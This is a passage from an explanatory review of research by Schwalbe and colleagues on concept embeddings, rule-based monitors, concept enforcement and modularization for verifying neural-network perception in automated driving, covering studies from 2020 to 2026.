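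Cheng and colleagues also show how a cut can make a proof practical. They verified only the layers after the cut, so the solver did not have to handle pixels or the large early layers. If they had allowed every conceivable output at the cut, the proof could have failed on values that no real road produces. They therefore assumed that the outputs stay within the range seen in the training data, which came from one section of a German motorway. The proof thus depends on an accurate concept model and on a monitor that checks this assumption while the car is driving and warns if it fails.

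### What has to cross the interface

Splitting a network simplifies its assessment only if the interface carries everything that the second module needs. The original network *f* must be equivalent to *h*(*c*(*x*)), where *c* computes the named concepts from the image *x* and *h* computes the result from those concepts alone. In general, a trained network has the form *h*(*c*(*x*), *r*(*x*)), where *r*(*x*) is everything else that the first module passes to the second.

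In the traffic sign classifier, digits are enough to tell a 30 km/h sign from a 50 km/h sign, but not to recognise a stop sign or a give-way sign. If engineers let only digits through, the second module cannot classify the other signs. If they also let the remaining outputs through, the second module still works, but they cannot fully specify its inputs or test it separately. They could add concepts for shape, colour and symbols until little remains in *r*, and retrain the second module, but they would then have to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. Later researchers found that even a small set of named outputs may carry more information than their names suggest.

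It may also be hard to find one place where all the necessary concepts are available. Near the end of the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues' detector for traffic in the neighbouring lanes did little better than a coin toss. They suspect that the network had discarded the information because its output did not depend on it. If an earlier layer still contains such a concept, engineers can cut the network there instead, but then more of the network remains after the cut. The general definition by Schwalbe and Schels would let an interface combine neurons from several layers, although every path from the image to the output would still have to pass through the interface.

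Finally, even if engineers show that the digit reader is usually right and that the second module handles correct digits properly, the second module will also receive the reader's mistakes. If the reader gives "3" and "8" similar confidence, the safety of the whole system depends on how the second module handles that output. The assessment therefore has to include errors passed between modules, but the six-step workflow has no step for measuring them.

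## 2020 to 2026: what later work tested and what it left untested

After January 2020 Schwalbe worked mainly on concept analysis, the only part of the proposal she had tested. She moved from traffic signs to faces and people, and looked for ways to turn concept outputs into safety evidence.

### Rules that imitate a network

If a short set of rules behaved like the network, an assessor could read the rules instead of the weights. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid searched for such rules in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021), work they first presented in 2020. They made collages of faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in the right places or mixed up, and fine-tuned three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, to tell the two kinds apart. All three classified more than 99% of 1,998 test images correctly.

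Next they trained concept models for eyes, nose and mouth. Because repeated training runs gave different vectors for the same concept, they averaged the vectors from 15 runs. For 100 images, a program recorded which parts the concept models had found and how the parts lay relative to one another. Aleph, a tool that learns logical rules from examples, condensed these facts into a rule for each network. Under the rule for VGG16, an image shows a proper face if it contains a nose above a mouth and a third part above the nose.

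The rules gave the same answer as their networks on 99.05% of the test images for AlexNet, 99.60% for VGG16 and 99.75% for ResNeXt-50. This agreement is only limited evidence that the rules describe how the networks reach their answers, because the networks solved the task almost perfectly and any other rule that solves it would also agree with them on nearly every image. Images on which the network fails would be a better test. Rabold and colleagues also concede that they did not check whether the three concepts cover everything the decision depends on.

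### Whether body size changes the representation

A distant pedestrian covers only a small part of the image. If a network represented small legs differently from large ones, engineers might need a separate concept model for each distance. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) looked for such differences in how AlexNet, VGG16 and the much larger object detector Mask R-CNN represented legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes.

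Schwalbe first had to improve Net2Vec, which scored a set IoU below 0.05 on parts of objects, a score a model could reach by marking the whole image as the concept. She then estimated each person's height in the image from labelled joints and sorted the people into far, middle, close and very close groups, using the first three in her experiments. For the two smaller networks, she compared concept models trained on one group with models trained on all of them.

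Training on a single group sometimes made the results for that group worse, which suggests that the network uses partly the same representation for all sizes. In the best layers, the cosine similarity between the single-group vectors and the general one was above 0.7, which is an angle of less than 46 degrees. The vectors for distant people differed most. Schwalbe concluded that the representations are mostly independent of size.

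The evidence is weakest for distant people. She left out very small figures, and set IoU penalises errors on small areas more heavily, so it is hard to tell a real weakness at long range from an effect of the score. The study did simplify the method by showing that larger windows, like the one in the traffic sign experiment, sometimes improved the results but were not necessary. In her later studies she read out concepts from one position at a time.

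### Checking a rule at every pixel

The study closest to the head rule is *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022). Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid checked whether two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, obey the rule that body parts belong to a person. Concept models supplied values for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, and the detector's own boxes supplied the value for "person".

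Ordinary logic has to turn each of these values into true or false. Fuzzy logic allows truth values anywhere between 0 and 1. In one of the versions they tested, called product logic, the rule "if *a*, then *b*" has the truth value

1 − a + a · b

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.9 for "eye" and 0.2 for "person". The rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28. The monitor outputs 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 and raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.5. If the values are 0.6 and 0.45 instead, the monitor outputs 0.33 and raises no alarm. Ordinary logic with a cut-off at 0.5 would treat both pixels as the same violation.

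Product logic also has a second definition of "if *a*, then *b*", which gives *b*/*a* whenever *b* is smaller than *a*. With 0.02 for "eye" and 0.001 for "person", the first formula yields 0.98, but the second yields 0.05 and triggers an alarm at a pixel with hardly any sign of an eye. Definitions of this second kind produced many false alarms in preliminary experiments.

To judge whole images, the monitor averages its values over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and takes the highest average, so a single stray pixel has little effect. An image counted as faulty if the detector had missed a person in half of the pixels of any such window. This covers both boxes that were too small and people the detector missed entirely.

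Schwalbe and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the monitor separates errors from correct output, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The monitor scored 0.83 to 0.85 on single pixels. On whole images, it scored only 0.62 to 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and 0.67 to 0.70 for EfficientDet. Fuzzy logic was slightly better than ordinary logic throughout.

They concluded that one rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors, but the results for whole images support this only weakly. The published scores imply that about 28% of images were faulty for Mask R-CNN and 58% for EfficientDet. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faulty images found. Raising an alarm on every image would score about 0.43 for Mask R-CNN and 0.74 for EfficientDet, and the best monitors reached 0.47 and 0.76. A stricter threshold was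 more useful for EfficientDet. At least 95% of the alarms were then right, although the monitor found only about a tenth of the faulty images.

The rule also helped find types of error. Some of the images with the worst scores showed people whom EfficientDet had missed because their faces were slightly covered. Mask R-CNN sometimes confused human features with those of animals and puppets. Engineers can add such images to the training data.

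All of this depends on the concept models, which were far from precise. With tuned thresholds, their set IoU for Mask R-CNN ranged from 0.184 for wrists to 0.436 for eyes. If the concept model misses the same person as the detector, the rule isn't violated and the monitor raises no alarm. The study also evaluated the rule only on test images, whereas the 2020 workflow called for proving it with a solver.

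### The dissertation's verdict in 2022

In her dissertation, Schwalbe describes the retraining scheme for concept enforcement as "just a proposal" that still lacked experimental verification, and she leaves the repair of internal representations to future work. For modularization, she points to the rule-based proxy models. These are small enough for an assessor to read, but the car would still run the original network, so they do not provide the separately testable parts that the 2020 workflow was meant to produce.

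She also conjectured that networks perform better when their representations match human concepts, because concept quality and network performance were correlated in her experiments. But she tested so few networks that their size could explain the correlation. In the fuzzy logic study, the detector with the better concept models was also about three times larger.

Her long list of remaining gaps includes robustness, representative data, the choice of test cases, changes in environment, and the reliability of machine learning libraries. It also includes problems that pruning may introduce, although pruning is the second step of the modularization workflow.

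### How reliable concept embeddings are

A safety argument needs a concept embedding that stays roughly the same when someone repeats the analysis. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, 2023) trained each concept model 15 times from different starting conditions, in three object detectors and three classifiers. They multiplied the mean F1 score by the mean cosine similarity between the runs, so a high result requires vectors that detect the concept well and point in similar directions.

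Concept vectors with fewer weights were much more stable. A vector with one weight per filter, applied to averages over the whole layer, reached a stability of up to 0.909 in the object detector SSD, while a vector with a separate weight for every filter and position reached at most 0.712. The larger vectors often detected concepts just as well but differed more between runs. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend the smaller vectors and at least 40 to 60 example images per concept. They also found that gradients are less stable in early layers, which affects the directional derivative that Schwalbe and Schels had proposed for measuring a concept's influence. They advise smoothing the gradients in those layers.

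For the detectors, Mikriukov and colleagues used legs, heads and torsos as concepts, but they made the test images by cutting patches out of photographs and placing them on random noise. This makes the comparison between vectors cleaner, but it cannot show how well an embedding works in real surroundings.

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025), Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and measured how well existing concept models still found them. The study covered seven networks and more than 50 concepts.

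Roads were among the backgrounds that consistently lowered the scores. With the Net2Vec method, the overlap score for "car" was 6.8% lower on road scenes than on arbitrary backgrounds, and the score for "street sign" was 9.7% lower. The score for "person" fell by 2.3%, though a second method showed a small gain. Backgrounds full of machinery lowered the score for "car" by 27.5%. Schwalbe and colleagues suspect that the concept models often use the background as additional evidence, as when they detect animals more easily in a field. The researchers could not fully explain why street signs are harder to detect on streets.

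A safety case that relies on a concept model's error rate on ordinary photographs may therefore underestimate its error rate in traffic. Training the concept models on varied backgrounds removed part of the bias. The rest may come from the network itself, which engineers would want to know. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail (2026)* uses concept directions to look for such faults. In networks that had learned to rely on the background when classifying birds, its method reliably found a separate direction that responded mostly to background.

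### Enforcing concepts

Concept enforcement advanced more outside Schwalbe's work. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published concept bottleneck models, which assign each unit in one layer to a named concept and compute the final answer from that layer. Training enforces the concepts, and the layer provides the kind of interface that modularization needs.

The drawback is that developers must choose and label the concepts before training, when they may not know all the relevant ones. The named concepts may also not be enough for the task. Mikriukov and colleagues describe an extension that adds automatically learned concepts to capture what the named ones leave out. This can improve the network's performance, but it brings back unnamed information at the interface, which makes separate testing difficult.

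Unnamed information can also pass through the named units. Suppose a unit for "head" outputs 0.71 for a person on pavement and 0.74 for a person on grass. Both values mean a head is probably present, but the next layer can learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed measures of leakage and found that these measures strongly predict how a model behaves when a person corrects its concept values. An engineer who has tested the second half of a network only with concept values free of leakage may therefore not know how it will behave in operation.

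Bottleneck models also have trouble with unfamiliar combinations of attributes. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built SUB, a set of 38,400 synthetic bird images, each showing a species with one attribute changed, such as wing colour. The models tested did not reliably recognise the new attribute. The models may have inferred a bird's usual attributes from its species instead of detecting each one. A pedestrian detector with the same weakness could report a head because it has recognised a person, which would make the head rule useless as an independent check.

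*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), a review that Schwalbe co-wrote, treats control over concepts as one of three main directions for the field and suggests borrowing methods from knowledge representation. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose a more specific plan in *Attack logics, not outputs*. They would search for small changes to an image that make a network break a rule, then retrain the network on the results. This is close to the last two steps of the 2020 enforcement workflow, with a search for counterexamples in place of a proof.

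Their example is the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. An ordinary attack succeeds if the network no longer outputs "stop sign", perhaps because it no longer detects the colour either. The new attack succeeds only if the network still outputs "red" and "octagonal" but not "stop sign". Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the set of successful outputs is never larger for the new attack than for an ordinary one. They expect this to make the search more efficient, and they expect the images it finds to be especially useful for retraining.

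They had not tested either expectation. Their planned experiments include the German traffic sign dataset, a standard benchmark for sign recognition. They also warn that retraining could destroy the attached concept outputs. Engineers could try to prevent this by freezing the early layers or retraining the concept models at the same time, but how well this works is an open question. A violation may also come from the concept model rather than the network. Concept outputs are noisy, so Dankworth and Schwalbe think the concepts are probably easier to fool than the logic connecting them.

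### Pruning and the search for modules

Modularization has had less follow-up. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) pruned trained image classifiers and measured their accuracy, how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and their robustness to natural image disturbances. Pruning improved all three substantially, which eases one of the worries in the dissertation, at least for image classification. But they did not examine whether pruning leaves a narrow place to split the network, or whether the outputs there correspond to concepts.

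Schwalbe's research group on correctable hybrid artificial intelligence, chAI, supported the work on attacking rules. Schwalbe started the group at the University of Lübeck and now leads it from Ulm. The German research ministry has funded it since September 2024. The group aims to verify knowledge that people can state in words, correct it inside a trained network, and build it in during design and training.

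The University of Lübeck's *Junior Research Group Correctable Hybrid Artificial Intelligence (chAI)* page lists three doctoral projects. One uses a network's intermediate outputs, for instance to check whether the network has learned the concept of a head. Another combines networks with classical symbolic programs such as robot planners. The third studies a network's components and connections, including where and how they could represent traffic rules. Splitting a trained network into meaningful modules requires solving a similar problem first.
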